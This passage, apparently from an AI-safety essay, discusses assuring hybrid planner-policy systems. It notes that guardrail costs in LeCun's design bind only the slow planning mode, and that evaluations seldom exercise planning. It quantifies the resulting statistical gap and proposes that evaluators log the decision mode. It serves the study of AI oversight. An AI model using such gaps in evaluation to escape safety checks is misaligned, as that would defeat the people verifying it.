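This approach doesn't require the AI system to be a planner. A verifier could check a learned policy's actions against a separate world model and block any that it can't prove safe. If an explicit model makes planners easier to assure, adding one to a learned policy may provide some of the same benefit.

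### If most decisions come from a learned policy

Millidge thought the most likely form of advanced AI was a hybrid that relies mainly on amortized functions, because running a trained network takes so much less compute than searching, but he was very uncertain. The MuZero experiments give this forecast some support, since agents trained with search kept most of their performance when they acted without searching.

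LeCun's own design is also a hybrid. In slides from 2022, he describes a slow mode that plans and a fast mode that uses a policy. The policy is trained on the planner's best actions, a process he calls "akin to amortized inference". The policy can then act alone or give the planner a starting point for its search.

In the fast mode, the system doesn't calculate the guardrail costs. They influence the policy only through its training examples, so unless the designers add a separate check, the claim of safety by design applies directly only to the slow mode. Evaluators have to make the same assumption about generalization for the fast mode as for any other learned policy.

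Millidge's forecast suggests that present evaluation methods would carry over better to a planning system that mostly uses its policy. But if the system plans mainly in unfamiliar situations, the tests will contain few examples of planning. Suppose the robot passes 3,000 independent trials and plans in only 2% of them. With only 60 planning trials, the upper limit on its failure rate when it plans is about 5%. As long as it plans in 2% of trials, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the limit on the overall failure rate. If the owners rearrange the building and the robot has to plan on 20% of its deliveries, this adds up to 1 point, even if the robot plans no worse than before.

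Evaluators can prepare for this by recording which mode the system used for each decision. They can also force the system to plan in situations where it would normally use the policy, and compare the two choices. If the choices often differ, a record made mostly in the fast mode would be a poor guide to what the system will do when it plans.
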